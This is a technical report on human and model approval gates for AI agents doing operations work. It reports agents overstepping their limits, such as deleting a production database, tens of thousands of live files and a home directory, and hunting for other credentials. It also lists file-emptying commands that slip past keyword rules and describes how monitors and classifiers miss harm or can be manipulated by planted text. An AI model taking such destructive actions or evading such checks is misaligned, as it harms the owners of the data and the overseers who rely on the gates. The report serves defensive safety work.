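Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident in all the results, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. If a review cost a quarter as much as an error, the rule in *Act or Escalate?* would let an agent act without review when its estimate was above 75%, so an agent with a 77% estimate would go ahead even though it usually fails. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost. An underconfident agent asks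 for reviews that aren't worth their cost.

Confidence estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the review had more information, but the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from prompts that told the model to look for bugs. A harness that uses confidence should therefore probably prompt the agent to say what could be wrong with an action as well as how sure it is.

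Training can also teach an agent to estimate at each step whether its attempt will eventually reach the goal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this with GRPO, a training method that already runs repeated attempts at each task and so shows which ones succeed. The paper reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure in several environments.

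However, an action can achieve the goal and still do damage. The agent described by He and Yu had to reduce disk use, and deleting the backups would have freed plenty of space. An agent trained to predict success on that task could be very confident that it would succeed, and be correct, while destroying the backups. An approval gate therefore needs an estimate of whether the particular action will do damage.

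It is safer to use an agent's confidence to add reviews than to skip them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person for approval when the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the action exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so even a confident agent needs approval to delete a backup.

### What current tools ask people to approve

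*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 widely used agent systems, many of them coding tools. As of April 2026, 15 could pause an agent to ask for approval. The systems differ in how much a single approval covers. The last column below is inferred from their designs, not from measured failures.

| What the person approves | Examples | Possible problem in operations |
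|---|---|---|
| One command | Claude Code, Cursor, Manus | Frequent requests with little context |
| One tool call | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions | A general tool, such as a shell, can do almost anything |
| A whole plan | Devin | The plan is sound but a command in it is wrong, or the system changes before the agent finishes |
| More permissions | Codex, Gemini CLI | The approval covers later actions that the person hasn't seen |

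Plan approval and command approval could work well together in operations. An engineer could approve a plan to free disk space by removing old logs, and the harness could still hold any deletion outside the log directory for approval. The engineer would get fewer requests than if every command needed approval, and could still catch mistakes in carrying out the plan.

The systems also differ in when they ask for approval. Claude Code's default mode asks about actions as they come up, while Codex lets commands run inside a sandbox and asks when a command needs access outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox protects production only if production is outside it. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute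 the deletion to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production.

Many tools also offer an "always allow" button, which permits similar actions without asking again. If a tool remembers only the name of a program, an engineer who approves `kubectl get pods`, which lists running programs, might also permit `kubectl delete` for the rest of the session. The survey found that permissions usually only grow during a session and users rarely reduce them afterwards. Operators can limit this by making each approval apply only to specific arguments and expire when the task ends.

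Few tools seem to use estimated risk to decide which actions need approval. Wang and colleagues write that no production system had adopted risk-based screening, although they also list Cursor as pausing when it estimates a high risk. They relied on public documents, so some tools may use risk scores that their makers haven't described.

### Why rules on command text fail

Rules that look for words such as `rm` or `delete` miss other commands with the same effect, as the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues showed. Emptying a file, for example, destroys its contents just as deletion does, and there are several ways to do it:

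```
truncate -s 0 backup.sql
cp /dev/null backup.sql
> backup.sql
```

None of these contains a word for deletion. An operator could add rules for all three, but an agent that can write its own scripts has more alternatives than rules could list.

The same command can also have very different effects:

| Command | Harmless case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl delete pod web-1` | The settings file points to staging | The settings file points to production |
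| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `DIR` names a temporary directory | `DIR` is empty, so the command starts deleting from the top of the filesystem |
| `terraform apply` | The configuration adds a server | The configuration removes a database |

A list of forbidden words can't separate these cases, because the difference is in the surrounding system. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that whether a request to delete all the `.tmp` files in a project is safe depends on how the project works.

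Rules work better on structured requests, such as the proposals that agents in He and Yu's system must submit instead of using an open shell. A rule can then cover every deletion on a backup volume, however the agent would have written the command. But the rule must still test the right condition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks to remove old backup files on condition that "active restores exist". The query behind this condition only counts the backup volumes, so the check would pass even if the agent had deleted every file on them.

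One of the fixed rules that He and Yu used for comparison had a similar weakness. It blocked the deletion of a database table unless the request referred to a backup, but it couldn't check that the backup worked.

Operators can also put the gate in the system that carries out the changes. The prototype by He and Yu connects to the Kubernetes server, which receives requests from any program to change the number of copies of a service. This would not be enough for the command that deleted the backups, because Kubernetes would receive a request to run `rm` inside a container, with no list of the files that `rm` would remove. The gate would again have only the command's text to judge. It is safer to deny the agent's account permission to run commands inside containers and give it a tested operation for removing old backups.

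## Showing a change's effects before approval, and undoing it afterwards

The text of an agent's command often doesn't reveal what the command will do, which is a problem for human reviewers as well as for rules that match the text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete the results of an old build and start a new one. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what `make clean` deletes, so the same command removes a folder of build results in one project and the source code and its history in another.

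Previewing a change, or running it somewhere its results don't yet affect production, is often more practical than having the reviewer read the code behind it. A Makefile, for example, may call another script, which may run a compiled program that people can't easily read.

### A cleanup script that followed links

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The details come only from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

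According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs and told it to test them on a copy of the project, called a mirror. Ten went smoothly, but for the last one the agent had to rebuild the mirror. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* explains that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in total.

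The script contained a protection against following links, but accounts differ on why it failed. The second TechRadar article reports that it protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that it checked for symbolic links, which are a different kind of link from junctions. In either case, a reviewer reading the script would have seen a safety check and might well have approved the script.

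A count of the files would have been better evidence. The old mirror held 7,332 files, so a preview reporting 55,550 deletions would have revealed the mistake. A list of paths might have helped less, because a file reached through a junction can appear to be inside the mirror. Previews should therefore print each file's real location.

### Dry runs

Some tools have a built-in *dry run*, which reports what a command would change without changing it. Suppose an agent turns on encryption for an existing Amazon database by changing one word in a Terraform file. The command `terraform plan` compares the file with the live system, and its output would include lines like these:

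```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform can't turn on this setting for an existing database, so it would delete the database and create a new, empty one. A reviewer who saw only the edited word could easily approve the change. The plan shows the deletion, and a harness can automatically hold any plan that destroys a resource containing data.

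Kubernetes has a similar check. With `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the cluster's server checks the agent's permissions, the fields and values in the request, and the cluster's policies, without saving the change. The `--dry-run=client` option never sends the change to the server, so it misses most of the problems these checks would catch.

The server checks only the object it would save, but background programs do much of the work in Kubernetes afterwards. For example, a dry run of `kubectl delete namespace staging` prints a single line about the namespace, which is a named group of resources. The real command also deletes every program and setting in the group. Other effects depend on things outside the preview:

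| Change | What a dry run reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a database | Terraform would replace the database | Nobody has a copy of the data |
| Reserve more memory for a program | The setting is valid and allowed | No machine has that much memory free, so the program can't start |
| Reduce a service from 10 copies to 4 | The new number of copies | Four copies can't handle Monday's traffic |
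| Close a port in a firewall | The rule that would change | Another company's service connects through that port |

The system can also change after the preview. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, and it won't apply it if its record of the system has changed since. But that record doesn't include changes someone made outside Terraform, such as in Amazon's web console. If an operator approves one plan and then runs `terraform apply` without the saved file and with confirmation switched off, Terraform calculates and applies a new plan that nobody has reviewed.

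Many commands, including `rm`, have no dry run. An agent can write a preview mode into its own script, but the preview and the deletion must use the same code to choose the files, or the preview may list the right files while the script deletes others. Any test of the script also needs to run where it can't do damage, such as in a disposable virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test of whether a cleanup script would refuse to delete a home directory. The check correctly identified the directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then reused the same variable and deleted the directory.

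### Holding file changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS is the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 reports of agents misusing files. It doesn't need a preview, because it lets the agent run a command but keeps the results apart from the real files:

1. The agent works in a view of the whole disk. When a command changes or creates a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone.
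2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end and either *commits* them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads from a sensitive location. The rule applies to the file's path, so it works the same way for `cat` and a Python script. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

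Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed and undid the damage in 8 projects. Without it, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 and asked the user in the remaining one.

In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source code but assumed this was normal. YoloFS still held the changes, so a user could have rejected them, but the study didn't test whether real users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. A user would find it much harder to spot a mistake among thousands of changed files.

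On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, which relies on its sandbox, succeeded every time without YoloFS, also with an average of 0.4 responses. YoloFS's main advantage over Codex is therefore the ability to inspect and undo changes. Its reading and writing speeds are within about 2% of the ordinary filesystem's.

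YoloFS's main limitation for operations work is that it holds back only changes to local files. The command that deleted the backups in He and Yu's scenario ran in a container on another machine, so YoloFS would not have stopped it. Programs outside the agent's view also keep using the old files until the user commits, so the agent can't check whether a new configuration fixes a service that is already running.

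### Running a command first and judging its effects

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues describe, also runs a command before anyone approves it, but it has a separate model judge each command before the agent continues. The agent works in a container without network access, and Caper does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. It withholds the output from the agent.
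3. It condenses the recording into a short report, typically 0.9 kilobytes instead of 62.5.
4. It gives an approver model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the user's request, the earlier conversation, the command and the report. The model replies "allow" or "block".
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the results and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

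Caper keeps the results of the trial run instead of running the command again, so the changes that remain are the ones the approver reviewed. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

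Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing what the user asked causes harm. In 275 of them, the harm comes from an instruction planted in a file or tool output, so the overall results reflect attacks as well as honest errors. The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends the hidden-damage projects to 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

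All the systems used the same model as the agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran each task once:

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
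| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode (rules and a model) | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The systems that judged only text blocked dangerous commands about as rarely as their safe counterparts, as expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's Auto Mode with Caper, keeping the same agent and approver models, the rate of harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

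The comparison with YoloFS is unfair because Wu and colleagues counted damage that YoloFS was still holding back for the user's review. They also reproduced its lists of changes and undo commands but blocked nothing, so the test apparently left out YoloFS's protection for secrets. Still, the result shows that agents can't always be relied on to undo their own mistakes. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

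Another test isolated the value of the report by changing what the approver received on the hidden-damage tasks:

| Evidence given to the approver | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| With effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| With effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects helped most by stopping the approver from blocking safe commands. A good approver is still necessary. With a weaker model as the approver, the report of effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it.

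Caper also did slightly worse than another system on some of the errors that matter most in operations. On SABER's data-destruction tasks, harm occurred in 14.3% of tasks with Caper and 13.0% with Auto Mode. On the filesystem-damage tasks, it occurred in 10.6% with Caper and 8.5% with CARE. Each category has fewer than 90 tasks, so these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think Caper is better at preventing deletions. Most of its overall lead came from other categories, such as leaked information and changes to code.

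The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the snapshots and recording added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. That is fast enough for most operations work, but many operations commands act on other machines. Without a network connection, a `kubectl` command fails inside the container, and the report shows only the attempted connection. To preview the command's effects, an operator would have to give the container a realistic copy of the cluster or use the cluster's own dry run. Even with a complete list of deleted backups, the approver wouldn't know that they were the only usable ones.

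### Approving one exact change

A preview protects the system only if the change that runs is the change the reviewer saw. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe how to enforce this with a *gateway*, a program that holds the credentials for the live system so that the agent doesn't need them. Suppose an agent wants to take a server called `node-7` out of service:

1. The agent submits the action, the server's name and the current version number of its settings, say 41. The number changes whenever someone changes the settings.
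2. After approval, a trusted service issues a signed grant for exactly those details.
3. The gateway compares the agent's request with the grant. If the request now names `node-8`, the gateway refuses it.
4. The gateway marks the grant as used, so it can't authorise a second change.
5. The target system checks that the version is still 41 and makes the change in one indivisible step. If the version is now 42, it refuses, and the agent needs a new approval.

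If the gateway did the check in step 5 separately from the action, someone could change the server in between. Not every system can combine the two, but Kubernetes can for updates to its own objects, because it rejects an update that carries an old version number.

A version number covers only one resource. In He and Yu's example, a service has three servers and needs at least two running. Two agents get approval to remove different servers, and each change matches its approval, but the two changes together leave only one server running. Preventing this would require approvals to share a record of how much capacity is left, which KedgeFlow does not yet have.

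Existing tools often don't tie an approval to the exact change. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten toolkits and protocols for building agents, and the researchers could test eight approval mechanisms for this problem. Three ran only the approved call, one gave partial protection, and four allowed the arguments to change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, use whatever arguments are in the saved run when it resumes. The paper is about attacks, but a bug or another process that edits the saved run could cause the same mismatch by accident. The researchers' gateway stores the approved call and runs that copy.

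The approver also needs to see the actual call, not only the agent's description of it. An agent that had misread `/backups/active/` might honestly ask to "remove unfinished backups". Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when the gateway showed them the actual call. Seeing the call also led them to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none, mostly because the test used placeholder text where a real request would have a message.

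The researchers designed the harmful requests as attacks, often with misleading descriptions, so the gain would probably be smaller for honest mistakes. No people took part. Other tests simulated human approvers with assumed habits. An approver that always trusted the agent's description did no better when the screen also showed the actual call. Removing the description cut successful attacks from 54% to 5%, but this result follows largely from the assumption that the approver always trusts the description.

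To catch the backup deletion, the approver would also have needed a preview of the files and a record of which backups engineers had successfully restored.

### Retrying without repeating a change

Sometimes a request reaches the live system but the reply gets lost. The agent then can't tell whether the change happened. It can safely retry if the request is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the number of copies to 6" is idempotent, but repeating "add 2 copies" would add 4.

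For a request that isn't idempotent, a unique identifier can prevent a repeat:

1. The harness sends "add 2 copies" with the identifier `req-5f2a`.
2. The service adds the copies and stores the identifier with the result, but the reply gets lost.
3. The harness sends the same request again with the same identifier.
4. The service finds the identifier in its records and returns the stored result without adding more copies.

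The harness should create the identifier, because a model that writes its tool call again may generate a different one. The service must save the identifier and make the change in a single atomic step, or a crash between the two could still cause the change to be made twice.

KedgeFlow is stricter. If a reply gets lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and still treats the grant as used, so it refuses a second attempt even under a new identifier. Before the agent can get a new approval, someone has to check the live system for the change and allow for the first request arriving late.

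In He and Yu's tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 grants produced one success per grant. When 32 calls used the same grant at once, only one change occurred, and a retry after a lost reply made no further changes. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated target and scripted approvals, and did not include crashes. They are good evidence that the basic logic works, but not that it would survive failures in production.

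KedgeFlow also can't tell when two approvals are for the same job. If an agent loses track of its first request when the harness condenses a long session, it could ask again and make the change twice. Recovering from a crash can also repeat a change. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier saved state and resuming the run executed the approved call a second time.

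### Rolling back a change

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version. It works well for settings and software releases because the old version usually still exists, but it doesn't bring back deleted data. If Terraform had replaced the database in the encryption example, returning to the old file would only replace it with another empty database.

Rollback can also fail when the data has changed in the meantime. A new release might convert customer records to a format that the old release can't read, so engineers should test the rollback in staging first. A rollback is also a change to a live system and can be applied to the wrong target, so KedgeFlow requires separate approval for each rollback. Waiting for that approval could prolong an outage, so an operator may prefer to approve a change and its exact rollback together.

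A deletion tool can move files to a holding area and remove them permanently a few days later. Railway's 48-hour window works similarly. The files still take up space until then, so the tool should report to the agent how much space it will free and when.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

The developer who lost 48,218 files had a Git repository, which normally stores earlier versions of a project. But the repository was on the same computer, and the script that deleted the files also deleted the stored versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local repository like this one from an independent backup. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly; a recent copy there would probably have survived.

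Even an online repository holds only the files that Git tracks. Zhong and colleagues note that developers often exclude secrets and large files, so these need a separate backup.

Storing a backup elsewhere protects it only if the agent has no credential that can delete it. The token in the PocketOS case could delete both the database and its ordinary backups. Operators can keep backups in a different account and use storage that blocks deletion before a set date. They should also regularly restore a backup to check that it works.

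### Staged rollout

Rollback takes less work if only part of the system has changed. In a *staged rollout*, software applies a change to a few machines first and continues only if they stay healthy. With 1,000 servers, it might change 10 first, then 100, then the rest.

The first group needs enough traffic to reveal a fault. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 requests and a 95% chance within 3,000. In practice the software needs more requests because it has to distinguish new failures from ordinary ones.

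Some faults appear only after the rollout has finished. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for days, and a service with too few copies may fail only at the busiest hour of the week. A staged rollout also doesn't protect anything the servers share, because one server with a faulty release can corrupt the database that all 1,000 servers use.

### Effects that nobody can undo

If an agent sends a password to an outside service, deleting the message doesn't make the password secret again. Engineers have to replace the password and check whether anyone used it. YoloFS reduces this risk by requiring permission before the agent reads a sensitive file. Caper withholds a command's output until the approver decides, and its report gives the type of secret but not the value.

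Other effects reach people and can't be fully undone. An agent can't unsend an email to 10,000 customers, and restoring a booking system doesn't help customers who arrived to collect a car while the system was down. Actions that could have such effects need approval before they run, even if every file involved has a backup.

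## How well people and models review risky actions

An approval gate prevents damage only if the reviewer recognizes a harmful action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people do. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

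Testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed 6 that a tester blocked. The other two numbers in this table follow from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
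|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own systems, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer looking after a real database might well be more careful, but even if engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss most of them.

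Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe requests the testers or auto mode blocked during the study. A reviewer who blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, either. If there were only a few, a different selection could change the 89% a lot.

### Fatigue and approval rates

Approval fatigue, the usual explanation for poor reviews, may account for some of the misses in the study. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But testers missed about 83% even when they were fresh, so fatigue within a session can't account for most of the misses. Part of the decline may also be due to more careless testers in the late group, since someone who approves everything quickly gets through more requests.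 Anthropic doesn't say whether it controlled for this.

Anthropic's usage data also fit the fatigue explanation without proving it. Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But most requests are safe, so a good reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | Approval rate |
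|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 1% of safe ones | 9 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 98.1% |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 0.3 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97.0% |

The careful reviewer has the higher approval rate.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, but only 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. People often reject a plan because they want a different approach, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists some files.

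Users' attempts to avoid permission requests are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox, where turning the checks off is more reasonable.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle requests. They interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

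| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writing, deletion and extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another described skipping review when work was due in three hours. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own habits, so their answers don't show how many dangerous requests they would catch. The answers suggest that people pay more attention when a request looks risky, so they may miss a dangerous command that looks routine.

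### Automation bias

Reviewers can also make mistakes when they aren't tired. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Psychologists studied it in other kinds of automation long before language models. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in both experts and novices. The review also found that people monitored automation less closely when other tasks competed for their attention, and that practice alone did not solve this.

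*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In operations, an engineer might confirm that a service is running after a change but never test whether its backups still work.

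People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did when the conditions are different. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who reviewed the actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

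This result doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the two tasks had little in common. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreaching. Any of these differences could have made the reviewer's job easier. Some of the actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed. 35% approved deleting the timesheet, which is closer to an operations error.

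### How auto mode's classifier works

A *classifier* is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case "allow" and "block". In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described how its classifier fits into the harness:

1. The harness runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without a review. It also follows the user's narrow allow rules, but sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python script.
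2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control.
3. For any other action, including most shell commands, it gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own text and the results of its tools.
4. The classifier makes a quick first decision in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs.
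5. If the answer is "block", the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If it still decides to block, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to asking the user. In an unattended run it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

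The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier. An agent that has misread a directory name may write a sincere and convincing explanation of why the directory is safe to delete. In a test where Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's text and tool results, it did worse on actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

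Without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent got a name from a query or invented it, for example when the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. Anthropic removes the results anyway because they could include text planted in a file to manipulate the classifier.

The classifier would probably have blocked the deletion in He and Yu's backup scenario, because its default rules cover irreversible destruction and a request to reduce disk use doesn't specifically authorise deleting backups. Another rule covers an agent that searches for other credentials after an authentication error, as the PocketOS agent did.

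Anthropic measured the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

| | Safe calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% |

In a session with 200 reviewed calls, the first decision alone would wrongly block about 17, and the full process about one. But the full process misses more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic's choice of the full process makes sense for everyday programming. For deletions in production, an operator might prefer to stop at the first decision and send everything it blocks to a person.

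The 17% is also uncertain because the sample is small. If it represents nine misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

### Why the two miss rates differ

Auto mode missed 17% of the overreaching actions in March and 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The tests used different kinds of cases, so the lower miss rate doesn't show that auto mode improved, although Anthropic strengthened it between March and August.

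In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In the tester study, the dangerous command was a substitute that the tester had presumably never asked for, so there was less reason to mistake it for something the user wanted.

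The March cases also can't show whether people would have done better, because some came from sessions in which an employee had already caught and denied the action.

Operations requests are often unclear about what the user authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous in this way. According to Yan's summary, auto mode missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. Auto mode also did poorly on Wu and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks, although they ran its classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's.

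Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

This comparison is closer to what operators want to know, but it isn't controlled. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

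### People or models for production changes

Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The main argument for involving people is that they know things that are missing from the agent's context. An engineer may know that `/backups/active/` holds the restore points, that a large customer is importing data tonight, or that a colleague is already working on the fault. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply such information if it hasn't been given it. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask people for clarification raised task success by up to 74%.

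They also argued that human review must be more reliable because, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code has since changed its default, which weakens that argument.

Engineers' knowledge of the system helps only if they read the request and apply what they know to it. Anthropic's recommendation assumes that people will do this for a few important changes. That assumption is plausible, but Anthropic's study didn't test it.

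A model can review every command in seconds and doesn't get tired over a long session. Operators can also test it on thousands of recorded actions before relying on it. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and from deleting training jobs using hundreds of GPUs.

The earlier cost example assumes a 1% error rate and a possible loss of $50,000. With those figures, catching 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $68 per review, and catching 89% prevents $445. These amounts are only illustrations, because neither catch rate comes from production.

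The reviewing model should at least work separately from the agent, because a model often does things it would reject as a reviewer. *SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer through its screen. When asked to review, GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405 of 450 harmful tasks, but as the agent it had gone ahead with 164 of those 405. These counts cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show how often the reviewer would stop safe tasks. A different model, or a mixed panel like He and Yu's, might also avoid some of the agent's mistakes.

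Yan's experiment tested a compromise in which a model reviewed every action and referred the doubtful ones to a person, with disappointing results. The model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all seven overreaching ones, to participants, who approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. Blocking all 10 would have stopped the seven overreaching actions, but also three that the task required.

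Participants received only a neutral description of each action, without the model's reasons for doubting it. Giving reviewers those reasons might help, but Yan didn't test that. Until someone does, operators should be wary of letting a quick human approval override a model's objection to a deletion. They could require a second engineer's approval or have the first engineer run the command personally.

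### What a good review needs

Effective review first requires a small number of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. But Yan's participants did no better with 10 requests than with 18, so reducing an already low number isn't enough by itself.

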